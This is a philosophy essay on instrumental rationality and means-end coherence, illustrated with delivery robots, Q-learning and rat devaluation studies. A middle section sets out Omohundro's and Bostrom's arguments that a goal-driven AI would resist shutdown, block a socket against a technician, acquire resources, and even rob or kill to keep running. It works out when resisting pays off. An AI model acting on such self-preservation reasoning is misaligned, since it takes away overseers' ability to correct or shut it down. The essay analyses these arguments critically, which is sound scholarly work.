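The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which a woman intends to drink a gin and tonic but mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Like the mistaken robot, she is coherent if she therefore intends to mix the contents of the bottle with tonic.

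Kiesewetter and Worsnip write in *Structural Rationality* that we can judge whether someone is coherent without knowing anything about her situation. If you intend to go to medical school, believe that you must take the entrance exam to do so, and don't intend to take it, we can tell that you are incoherent without knowing whether medical school would suit you. They also discuss Broome's example of Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational to ignore it if she is entirely unaware of it. Broome and others conclude that two people can't differ in how rational they are unless their minds differ in some way.

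Suppose the knowing robot and the mistaken robot both leave without charging, though each still intends to deliver its parcel and believes it must charge first. If the requirement applied only to agents who *know* that a means is necessary, the knowing robot would violate it and the mistaken robot would not. But both robots have ignored the same conclusion, so it is more plausible that both are incoherent, even though the mistaken robot will deliver its parcel.

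Truth matters if we want to guarantee that an agent who intends an end also intends whatever is *in fact* necessary for it. The driver is coherent, but she doesn't intend to take the road that actually goes to Memphis. If she had a true belief about which road she needed, remained coherent and kept her end, she would intend to take it. Lee sometimes writes of right belief instead of knowledge, and at the moment of decision true belief seems to be enough, as it was for the robot whose stuck gauge happens to be right.

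But knowledge may make a difference later. Suppose this robot and the knowing robot are both queuing for the dock when they receive a message that many gauges in the fleet have stuck. The knowing robot has seen its gauge fall steadily all morning, so it ignores the warning and stays in the queue. The other robot, whose gauge hasn't moved for a week, stops believing that it needs to charge, leaves the queue, and runs out of power on the road. So an engineer who wants to predict what her robots will do over several days should find out both what they believe and what those beliefs are based on.

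### Acting without knowing that one will succeed

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. If she was right, intentionally pursuing a subgoal would require knowing what one is doing, but not whether the subgoal is necessary. Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote a counterexample from Donald Davidson. A man writes heavily on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor believes with any confidence that he is succeeding. But if he is, Davidson says, he is "certainly doing it intentionally".

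Kneer writes in *Success and Knowledge in action* that philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's thesis because of this example. He defends her but thinks there is an even more powerful objection, that the man can't know he will succeed while he is still writing because there is no fact yet about whether he will. Shepherd and Carter use a case of their own to argue that acting intentionally doesn't require knowledge, though they think the two may still be closely connected in some other way.

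Davidson's carbon-copy example suggests that an agent can pursue an end while seriously doubting that she will reach it. It shows less about means. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but he may know that he can't make ten copies without pressing hard, and this is presumably why he does it. So we still need a case like the road to Memphis to show that someone can pursue a means without knowing that it is necessary.

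Some philosophers would deny that the man making copies intends to make ten, because they think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, argues against them with the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log but has no opinion about whether he'll manage it. Gilbert Harman has suggested that in such cases the person intends only to *try*. But suppose the man believes that he'll lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. Brunero thinks this man is clearly incoherent. Harman's suggestion can't explain why, because the man can try to lift the log without bending his knees, as he did, unsuccessfully, last time. Similarly, the man making copies may doubt that he'll succeed, but he must still intend to press hard if he believes that he won't make ten copies otherwise.

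### Three ways out of incoherence

Like Kant's principle, means-end coherence can have wide or narrow scope. On the narrow-scope version, which corresponds to what Schroeder calls consequent scope, rationality requires anyone who has the end and the belief to intend the means. On the wide-scope version, it requires only that she not have the end and the belief without intending the means.

If people ought to do whatever rationality requires of them, the narrow-scope version implies that the bank robber ought to bring a gun. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because the robber obligates himself merely by adopting an end. False beliefs can cause it too, since the woman with the bottle of petrol would be obligated to intend to mix it with tonic. On the wide-scope version, she can comply by realising what is in the bottle.

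Brunero illustrates the wide-scope version with someone who intends to travel to New York this afternoon and believes that he'll get there only if he intends to buy a plane ticket, but who doesn't intend to buy one. He can become coherent by intending to buy a ticket, by giving up the trip, or by no longer believing that he needs to intend to buy one. He isn't required to choose any particular one of these. So even if we were certain that he would be coherent by noon, we couldn't infer that he would buy a ticket unless we also knew that he would keep both his end and his belief. An agent that can't give up its end can become coherent only by forming the intention or dropping the belief.

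Several philosophers, including Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, object that these ways out are not equally rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, the objection is that giving up the belief seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means. Giving up the end may also seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. The wide-scope version seems unable to explain these differences.

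Brunero replies to this objection with the example of a student who intends to pass a test and believes she must intend to study to pass, but doesn't intend to study. He grants that it seems most rational for her to intend to study, less rational to give up on passing, and least rational to give up her belief. But he denies that this is a problem for the wide-scope version. He treats means-end coherence as a local requirement, and compares it in some respects to what W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, which other duties can outweigh. Someone who drives past an accident to keep a promise to meet a friend fulfils one duty but neglects another. We can say something similar about a student who talks herself out of believing that she needs to study. She is no longer incoherent, but she has a different fault, because her new belief goes against her evidence.

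This reply is more convincing once we see that the ranking varies from case to case. If the student's teacher has just announced that everybody will pass, the most rational thing for the student to do is give up her belief that she must study. The same would be true of the driver's belief if she saw a sign for the quarry. In these cases, new evidence changes which response is most rational without changing the requirement of coherence. However, the wide-scope version doesn't tell us which steps in reasoning are correct, so its defender needs a separate account of that. Chris reasons from his plan to buy a boat and his belief about money to a plan to borrow, but it would be absurd for him to reason from not planning to borrow to the conclusion that he doesn't need a loan.

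It is also hard to say what is wrong with an incoherent person if none of her attitudes is wrong on its own. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe one proposal, that people are incoherent when their combination of attitudes guarantees that at least one goes against their reasons, whatever their situation. Critics have replied with cases like this one. Your evidence shows that you must get on your bike to go to the supermarket, and you have good enough reason to go but would do nothing wrong by staying at home. It then seems permissible to intend to go and to believe that you must get on your bike. Since you don't have to go, it also seems permissible not to intend to get on your bike. But you would be incoherent if you did all three at once.

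### When belief falls short of certainty

Núñez has raised a problem for even this careful form of the requirement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man intends to arrive on time and believes he can do so only by stealing his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do. He also thinks there is a very small chance, say 3 percent, that he could make it by bicycle. People can believe something outright without being certain of it, so he can still believe outright that he won't arrive on time unless he intends to steal the car. He gets on his bicycle and pedals as fast as he can. He is incoherent by the definition above, but cycling seems quite sensible.

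The encyclopedia suggests that we could describe arriving on time as the cyclist's *goal*, and say that it is rational for him to have this goal but not to intend to achieve it. But this helps only if people can coherently neglect means they believe are necessary for their goals. Brunero, who co-wrote the entry, argues in his paper on cognitivism that they can't. He thinks the man with the log would be incoherent even if lifting it were only his goal. If so, calling arriving on time a goal doesn't make the cyclist coherent.

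The two men do differ in that the cyclist is acting on the possibility that his belief is false, whereas the man with the log isn't pursuing any alternative to bending his knees. One might therefore say that a belief about means puts an agent under the requirement only if she relies on it in deciding what to do. Or one might replace "believes" with "is certain" in the definition. The cyclist would then be coherent, but so would many people who seem not to be. The knowing robot, for example, could intend to deliver its parcel, know that it had to charge, and drive off without charging, and still be coherent as long as it allowed a one-in-a-million chance that its gauge was wrong.

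## Acting on a subgoal that is thought useful but not necessary

The cyclist who sets off with a 3 percent chance of arriving on time thinks that cycling gives him a better chance than staying at home, but he doesn't think he has to cycle to arrive. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, describe all agents in roughly this way. On their account, an agent takes a means when it expects to do better with it than without it, even if it doesn't believe the means is necessary.

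### The expected-utility rule

A *utility* is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it will happen if the agent takes that action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* stands for each possible outcome of the action *a* in turn. An agent that follows the rule takes the action with the highest expected utility.

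Suppose a delivery robot isn't sure that its battery will last the trip. If the battery lasts, leaving at once is certain to succeed. Charging first removes any doubt about the battery but takes an hour, and there is one chance in ten that the recipient will have gone out by then. Delivery is the robot's only end, so we can give it a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Let *p* be the robot's credence that the battery will last:

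EU(charge first) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(leave at once) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The robot charges whenever *p* is below 0.9. If *p* is 0.8, it charges even though it thinks it could probably deliver the parcel without charging, and it may well be right. Charging is necessary only if the battery would otherwise fail, so the robot's credence that charging is necessary is 1 − *p*. It charges whenever that credence is above 0.1.

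Suppose the battery is almost dead and charging is necessary, but the robot wrongly puts *p* at 0.95 and drives off without charging. It hasn't given up its end, and it has made no mistake in reasoning from its credences. The state of the battery affects its choice only by affecting *p*. A robot that is certain its battery will fail has a *p* of 0, so it will charge if charging offers any chance of success. So for an agent with a single end, a means that it is certain it needs is just the extreme case of a means worth taking.

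The rule can also favour finding out more before acting. Bostrom mentions the standard measure of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision with the information minus that of the best decision without it. Suppose the overconfident robot could run a perfectly reliable test of its battery with no loss of utility. It would leave if the battery passed and charge if the battery failed, so its expected utility would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. That is 0.045 more than it expects from leaving without the test, so it should run the test. It would then discover that it has to charge. A robot with a *p* of exactly 1 would expect no gain from the test.

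### Means that are not necessary

Many philosophers who don't start from decision theory also think it is too narrow to consider only necessary means. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) proposes the "facilitative principle". If someone has a reason to do something, and no competing reason defeats it, she has reason to follow any one (but only one) of the plans open to her that would make it possible. Someone with such a reason to be in Oxford has reason to fill up the car and drive there, take the train, or beg a lift from a friend, though no single one of these is necessary. Raz does require that a plan offer "reasonable chances" of success. If his grandmother lives on Easter Island and there is an air travel strike, he still has a reason to visit her today but no reason to buy a plane ticket.

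On Raz's view, people can have a reason to do something without recognizing it, and even without having the end it serves. In another of his examples, Annabel cares only about her career, but she still has reason to buy food for her two-year-old, though she may not buy any. A traveller who hasn't heard about the strike will probably buy a ticket that he has no reason to buy. So we can't use the principle to predict what people will do unless we also know what they recognize and care about.

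According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood have suggested that the focus on intentions and beliefs about necessary means, which goes back to Kant, is too narrow, and that a theory of instrumental rationality should also consider desires and beliefs about means that aren't necessary. Desires vary in strength and means vary in how much they help, so a theory that includes both has to explain how to combine these two quantities, which the expected-utility rule multiplies.

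The expected-utility rule also gives a sensible answer about means that contribute to an end without affecting whether it comes about. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. Drug 2 would at first neutralize Drug 1, then combine with it to form a third drug that also relieves the pain. If the doctor gave both, Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief. But she seems to have no reason to give it, however cheap it is, because the patient will get relief anyway. Under the rule, Drug 2 is worth nothing to her because the probability of relief is the same with or without it.

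Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) treats non-necessary means differently. Brunero (2023) explains in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* that Tenenbaum starts from what an agent is already intentionally pursuing, and that his basic principles don't mention probabilities. For Tenenbaum, an agent pursuing an end can reason from it to pursuing actions that would together be sufficient for it, or that would contribute to it. Tenenbaum also thinks it irrational to pursue an end while knowingly taking none of the means that would be sufficient for it.

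Brunero thinks that starting from intentional pursuit leaves out people who have made a decision but haven't yet acted on it. Suppose someone has decided to swim in a race tomorrow, believes that he must register tonight, and doesn't intend to. He seems irrational, though he hasn't yet done anything to pursue that end. Tenenbaum could reply that the pursuit begins with the decision and that actions often have gaps in them, as when someone baking a cake stops to check on the cat. But if the swimmer never takes a step towards the race, no action follows the gap.

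Brunero's other objection concerns sufficient means. Patty, the new chair of a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on moral grounds. Instead, she lobbies the dean's advisers and writes a detailed request, though she isn't sure this will work. Brunero argues that Patty isn't irrational, even though she rejects the only means she knows to be sufficient.

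Tenenbaum suggests that in cases of this kind the agent should revise her end. Patty's end would now be *trying* to get a hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero replies that Patty herself would say her end was a hire, not an attempt at one. He also thinks the suggestion is too lenient. Suppose a second Patty could get her logician just by picking up some paperwork at Mathematics Hall, but has a phobia of the building and lobbies the dean's advisers instead. If being unwilling to take a sufficient means were enough to change an agent's end, she would be as rational as the first Patty. Brunero concludes that what matters is whether an agent has good reasons for being unwilling.

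The expected-utility rule doesn't settle this dispute. If we give each Patty a large negative utility for the thing she refuses to do, the rule treats them alike. Anyone who wants to criticize only the second Patty also needs to explain which preferences are reasonable.

### A necessary means that is not worth taking

Professor Procrastinate can't write his review unless he accepts the editor's invitation, but he probably won't write it even if he accepts. Suppose that if he declines, the editor will find a competent replacement, and that his own review has a utility of 10, the replacement's review 6, and no review 0. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of writing it, accepting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and declining has a utility of 6. He should therefore decline, although accepting is necessary for the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him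 with Professor Dispatch, who is in the same position but very likely to write the review. If Dispatch puts his chance at nine in ten, accepting has an expected utility of 9, and he should accept.

Some philosophers resist the advice that Procrastinate should decline the invitation. He *could* write the review, and it seems he ought to. If he ought both to accept and write it and to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do. Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that this conclusion is hard to accept, and one way to avoid it is to say that Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation after all. The disagreement is about whether he may treat his own laziness as a given, like the weather, when it is up to him whether to be lazy. Raz thinks that if someone certainly won't do something, there is no reason to take steps that would facilitate it, even if he could do it.

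Whoever is right about what Procrastinate ought to do, accepting would mean giving up the replacement's review. If he valued only a review written by himself, he would accept, because accepting would give him one chance in ten of producing it and declining would give him none. Similarly, if Patty cared only about getting a hire, she would blackmail the dean. An agent with only one end will take means that most people would reject as too unreliable or too unpleasant, as long as it can't find better ones.

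### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a 2008 conference volume), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes the argument in terms of expected utility, using a chess robot that values winning as many games as possible against good players. If somebody unplugs the robot, it will win no more games. A future in which that happens therefore has very low utility, so the robot will adopt the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. It also needs computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against burglary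 or murder, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers, rob banks, and if necessary kill a person who keeps trying to unplug it.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, describes staying on as if it were one of Kant's indispensable means. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once it is off, then it should try to avoid being turned off. But even if staying on is necessary for winning more games, any particular way of staying on may not be. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a technician will unplug it if it does nothing. It then expects to win 700 games by doing nothing. If blocking the socket would reduce the risk to 10 percent, it expects to win 900 games by blocking it. It therefore blocks the socket, even though it would probably have stayed on without doing so.

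If blocking the socket would instead alarm the technician and raise the risk to 60 percent, the robot expects only 400 games from blocking it, so it leaves the socket alone. It values staying on just as much in both cases. Omohundro's argument establishes that the robot has something to gain from staying on, but whether it will resist also depends on what it thinks resisting would achieve.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work about advanced AI, similarly argues that to show many agents would pursue a subgoal, one must show that it serves their ends better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A person can get to San Francisco by paying 20,000 dollars for a plane ticket, but this is a poor plan if somebody else is selling one for 400. The entry suggests that a very general subgoal, such as acquiring resources, will probably pass this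 test because "don't acquire resources" is rarely the best strategy. A specific one, such as mining resources with pickaxes, is much more likely to fail.

An agent that thinks a subgoal is useful doesn't need a separate urge to pursue it. Nearly all the people on an aeroplane have bought tickets, but not because they enjoy buying them. A strong chess program doesn't need a rule about protecting its pawns. It usually protects them because this tends to help it win, and it sacrifices one when that improves its chance of checkmate. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason. He observes that filing a tax return is useful for many human ends, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

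A common objection is that real chess programs don't do this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This seems right for ordinary chess programs. Unplugging isn't a move in chess, so a program that considers only positions on the board has no credence about what would happen if somebody unplugged it. The objection is weaker against the robot Omohundro imagines. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, assumes in part of its argument that a system can work out, at least roughly, what its actions will lead to. A chess robot would have to model its power supply, the technician and itself before it could conclude that it should guard the socket.

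### Bostrom's proviso about intelligence

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers what agents will pursue from what would actually help them. But an agent that follows the expected-utility rule acts on its credences, which may be wrong. To address this, Bostrom limits the thesis to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", which he expects to recognize what would help them.

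This proviso and Kant's knowledge condition are both needed because a means can serve an agent's end without the agent realizing it. Kant requires the agent to know one fact about one action, and he concludes that an agent who completely wills the end will certainly will the action. Bostrom requires a general ability and concludes only that the agent is likely to pursue the subgoal. The robot that put *p* at 0.95 may have been an excellent reasoner with a bad gauge. A more intelligent robot would be more likely to think of testing the battery, but it could still be unlucky.

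Bostrom calls these considerations instrumental reasons, but he and Raz use the word "reason" differently. Raz denies that a would-be murderer can give himself a reason to poison someone just by making the death his goal. Bostrom is interested in what a system would do, and he sets aside whether its behaviour would be justified. He would say that a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips has an instrumental reason to acquire steel, even if nobody has any use for the paperclips.

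His argument for self-preservation is about agents whose goals extend into the future. In many situations, such an agent could make success more likely if it is still around to act later, so it has an instrumental reason to try to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. He claims only that this holds under a fairly wide range of conditions and that the agent would care about its survival "to some degree".

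We can measure that degree by taking the probability the agent assigns to its goal being achieved if it survives and subtracting the probability it assigns if it doesn't. Suppose a robot thinks it has a 0.9 chance of delivering its parcel, and that if it breaks down, another robot will take over with the same chance of success. If the robot values only the parcel's arrival, its own survival is worth nothing to it. If the other robot is more reliable, the first does better by handing over the parcel and shutting itself down. Bostrom points out that software agents may be able to switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular copy need not matter much. Omohundro thinks a system with many copies would still usually want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment.

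Bostrom's argument for resource acquisition depends heavily on how much effort it takes. He argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could turn space, matter and energy into almost anything it valued, and could obtain them with very little effort by launching a single self-replicating space probe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to build computers for planning and strengthen its defences. He applies this argument even to a superintelligence without competitors, though he admits that one might expect it to be content with a modest amount of computing power.

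He applies this even to an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications. If it is 99 percent sure after the first check and 99.9 percent sure after the second, the second check has raised its expected utility by 0.009. A third will add even less, but the agent will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside.

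The paperclip maker shows how much it can matter whether we describe an agent in terms of beliefs or credences. An agent that pursued only the means it believed necessary would stop as soon as it believed outright that it had made 32 paperclips. An agent that maximizes expected utility can keep acquiring resources long after that, even though it is almost certain it doesn't need them.

The argument is weaker for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily or turn them into something useful. According to Bostrom, such agents may often find that acquiring resources isn't worth the effort. Agents with powerful rivals may find the same, especially if the rivals have already taken the resources within reach. He adds that an agent uncertain whether it has such rivals faces strategic problems that nobody yet fully understands. How many goals would favour survival and resources is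 a separate, mathematical question.

### Whether credences have to be inside the agent

On this account, the robot at the dock needs credences, but it doesn't need to know or outright believe that charging is necessary. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have credences.

On one view, credences are real internal states that help cause what an agent does. The robot might store 0.8 as the probability that its battery will last, and compare it with a threshold of 0.9 before each trip. An engineer could test this by changing the stored number to 0.95 and seeing whether the robot left without charging. An agent that had no such state, in any form, wouldn't have the credence.

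The other view is based on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered an agent whose preferences among all possible acts are consistent in several ways. For example, if it prefers act A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. He proved that if an agent's preferences meet all his conditions, there are probabilities and utilities on which it always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Some philosophers and economists conclude that having credences is just having preferences of this kind. On their view, the probabilities are part of the best interpretation of the agent's choices and need not each correspond to something inside the agent.

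Suppose an engineer can't look inside the robot but can offer it a courier with a known success rate. If the robot hands over the parcel whenever the courier's rate is above 80 percent, and otherwise prefers leaving at once, she can attribute to it a credence of 0.8 that its battery will last, because she knows that it values only delivery. If she didn't know this, she could explain the same choices by a credence of 0.95 and a strong aversion to breaking down on the road. Savage rules out this second kind of explanation by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the circumstances in which the agent gets it.

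Omohundro's lecture is close to this second view. He claims that any agent, whether it consists of neural nets, theorem provers or something else, must "behave as if" it maximized expected utility, since otherwise others could exploit it. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would waste its energy driving in circles. Bostrom is less sure that agents will remove all such inconsistencies, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that never bets, may have little to lose by keeping some of them. Omohundro also thinks that self-improving systems will eventually represent their utility functions explicitly, in order to protect them when they modify themselves. But this is a separate prediction, and it isn't part of what he means by behaving as if one maximized expected utility.

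If credences are only attributed, an agent's subgoals are harder to predict from its goal. Suppose the chess robot lets the technician unplug it. An interpreter can say that the robot must have thought resistance would fail, and therefore maximized expected utility after all. The prediction that it will resist can be wrong only if we have an independent way of telling what it expects. We might look inside the robot, observe its other choices, or assume, as Bostrom does, that it is intelligent enough for its credences to fit the evidence.

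The habit robot, which goes to the dock whenever its gauge reads below 20 percent, makes too few choices for Savage's theorem to apply. If it is delivering to the house next door and the recipient may soon go out, going to the dock first lowers its chance of success. An engineer could still claim that the robot is maximizing expected utility because it believes a battery below 20 percent can't carry it even fifty metres, and nothing else the robot does would prove her wrong.

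## Pursuing a subgoal without representing it as a means

An engineer can explain why the habit robot goes to the dock without crediting it with a strange belief about short trips. Its designers rewarded it for deliveries, and on its practice trips it rarely delivered anything unless it charged first. This explanation includes the end and what the end required, but no belief of the robot's. If an explanation like this is enough, an agent can pursue a subgoal without representing it as a means.

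### Aristotle on what an end requires

Aristotle distinguished between what cannot be otherwise and what must be so *if* a certain end is to come about. The second is hypothetical necessity. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams, and somebody must put them together in a certain way. Aristotle applied the idea to living things as well as to crafts. Hypothetical necessity relates an end to the materials and structures it needs, whether or not anyone is thinking about them.

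Fourie has extended this idea to AI systems. A bed is for sleeping on, so it has to be stable, roughly level and long enough to lie on. These requirements come from an end that people have imposed on the wood, not from the wood itself, and the bed doesn't represent them. On Fourie's account, AI systems also get their ends from outside, through design, training and deployment. If a system has to achieve its end over a long period in a particular environment, some conditions will be necessary for success, even if no human specified them as subgoals. For example, acquiring resources may become necessary for a system that has to carry out long plans where resources are scarce.

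Fourie allows that some behaviour only looks like pursuing a subgoal without representing it as a means. In one of Aristotle's examples, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Similarly, a robot might charge on every trip only because a magnet in the dock catches it as it rolls past. The robot's goal doesn't require this charging, and nobody aimed at it.

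The account explains how charging can be necessary without anyone knowing it, but not why the robot charges. "If the parcel is to arrive, the robot must charge" is just as true of a robot that leaves without charging and breaks down on the road. A bed is stable because a carpenter knew what beds need and built it accordingly. But the habit robot's designers may not have known that it needed to charge, since they only rewarded deliveries. Something in its training, rather than its designers' knowledge, must therefore explain why it charges.

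### How a robot can learn to charge without a model

*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward, and Q-learning is one of its standard methods. In the simplest version, the robot keeps a table of numbers, each estimating how much reward will follow a particular action in a particular situation. Engineers call the method *model-free* because the robot never estimates how likely an action is to lead from one situation to another.

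Suppose the robot's battery is either low or full, and the robot can either charge or go. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. All the numbers start at 0. After each action, the robot changes one entry in the table:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the robot took, *r* is the reward it received, and *s′* is the situation that followed. The term max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest number in the table for that new situation, and it is 0 once the trip is over. The learning rate α, set to 0.5, determines how far the entry moves, and the discount γ, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less.

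On its first successful trip, the robot happens to charge before it goes. Charging earns nothing, and the table has only zeros for a full battery, so the entry for charging stays at 0. Going then earns 1, so the entry for going with a full battery rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to 1. On the second trip, charging still earns nothing, but the table now has 0.5 for going with a full battery, so the entry for charging rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

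| Entry | At the start | After one successful trip | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge when low | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Go when full | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Go when low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that picks the action with the highest number will now charge whenever its battery is low. If it keeps delivering this way, the entry for charging will approach 0.9 and the entry for going with a full battery will approach 1.

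Nothing in the table represents the fact that charging fills the battery. The robot used its new situation to update a number and kept only the number, so it can't predict what its gauge will read after an hour at the dock. The table also doesn't show whether charging is necessary. The 0 for going with a low battery may mean that the robot has always broken down when it tried this, or that it has never tried. If a low battery were enough for 60 percent of trips, a robot with a lower learning rate would settle on roughly 0.6 for going and 0.9 for charging, and would still charge.

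A defender of the credence view could reply that the numbers are representations too. Only deliveries earn a reward, so a high entry for charging might seem to represent the fact that charging leads to delivery. This reply has some force on Dretske's account, since the entry's function is to be high only if reward is likely to follow. But the entry is about reward in general. If the designers also rewarded the robot for parking neatly at the dock, the entry would combine both rewards, and the robot couldn't separate out the part due to deliveries.

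This matters when the end loses its value. Suppose the designers stop rewarding deliveries after the second trip. On the next trip, the entry for charging rises from 0.225 to 0.45, because the robot updates it using the entry for going, which is still 0.75. The entry for going then falls to 0.375. One trip later, the entry for charging falls to about 0.39. A robot that charged for the sake of delivering could stop as soon as it learned that deliveries were worth nothing.

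### Anscombe's question

Many philosophers would say the habit robot isn't pursuing a means at all. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". In this sense, a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "I was startled" explains why somebody knocked a cup off the table, but as a cause, not a reason. The question still applies if the person answers "for no particular reason", but not if he answers "I did not know I was doing that".

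In her best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives the intention with which he does the previous action. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia article about her book, Thompson (1998) points out that the man's own reasoning goes in the opposite order, from the end back to the means.

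If the knowing robot could talk, it could say that it was going to the dock in order to deliver a parcel. For the habit robot, the best explanation we can give is that its gauge reads 15 percent, which is a trigger rather than a purpose, more like a noise that startles someone into jumping.

Being able to talk isn't essential, though. Anscombe also discusses intention in animals, and Frey (2023) stresses that on Anscombe's view we can typically observe one another's intentions and need to ask only when we are uncertain. If a dog paws at a cupboard and stops when it sees its food on the table, we can usually tell that it was after the food.

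Anscombe also holds that someone does P in order that Q only if he treats accepting "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If the man learns that pumping will flush the poison out of the tank, he can carry on pumping, but no longer in order to poison anyone. This condition is much weaker than Kant's knowledge condition, because the man doesn't have to think that pumping is the only way to poison the household, or even that it will probably work.

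The habit robot doesn't meet even this condition. Suppose an electrician miswires the dock so that charging locks the depot doors. A robot that charges in order to deliver would stay away from the dock once it learned this. The habit robot can't take in such a fact, so it would have to be locked in, perhaps several times, before its table changed.

### Rats that no longer want the food

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts an animal's action as goal-directed if it depends on the animal's knowledge of what the action brings about and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. A habit, by contrast, is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome.

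To tell them apart, experimenters change the value of the outcome. They train rats to press a lever for food, then make the food repellent. *Investigating habits* describes an early version in which Adams did this by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. The experimenters then return the rats to the lever but give them no food. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that any change in how much the rats press must then reflect what they learned in training. If food were still arriving, a rat with no idea what the lever did could gradually learn to press less because something nasty kept following, as the robot's table would. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, a control group usually goes through the same procedure with a food not used in training.

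In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses and rats that had earned it with 500. Devaluing the food made the rats with 100 presses press less, but made no difference to those with 500. The less practised rats were like the three robots that would skip the dock when the address is next door, and the others were like the habit robot. Even in less practised rats, Dickinson noticed a few presses that seemed unaffected by the devaluation, and he suspected these were habits.

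In the formal version of the task that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates, an agent must press a lever and then enter the food magazine to get a reward of 1, which changes to −1 after the food has become poisonous. The task resembles the robot's because pressing the lever, like charging, earns nothing by itself. A Q-learner that encountered the poisonous food only in the magazine would lower its Q-value for entering the magazine and leave its Q-value for pressing the lever unchanged.

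Dickinson has suggested that practice might have this effect because an animal that presses at a high and constant rate rarely experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it no longer maintains a representation of what pressing causes. In an experiment that supports him, Klossek and colleagues trained people to perform two actions that played different video clips. Some participants could choose between the actions throughout, while others practised one at a time. After watching one of the clips until they were tired of it, participants who had been free to choose switched to the other action, but those who had practised one at a time went on using both equally. Something similar could happen to a robot that needs to charge. The more reliably it charges, the less often it finds out how it would do without charging, and so the less evidence it collects that charging is necessary.

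The shift from goals to habits is less regular than summaries of the research suggest. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce it in people, although others say they have succeeded. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after 2 or 8. A fluent action is also not always a habit. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, reports that rats performing a practised sequence of actions were as goal-directed after 60 days as after 20.

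A rat that keeps pressing may also want the food more than the experimenters think. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters may mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they haven't devalued the outcome enough. So when a rat stops pressing, that is stronger evidence that it represents pressing as a means to food than carrying on would be evidence that it doesn't.

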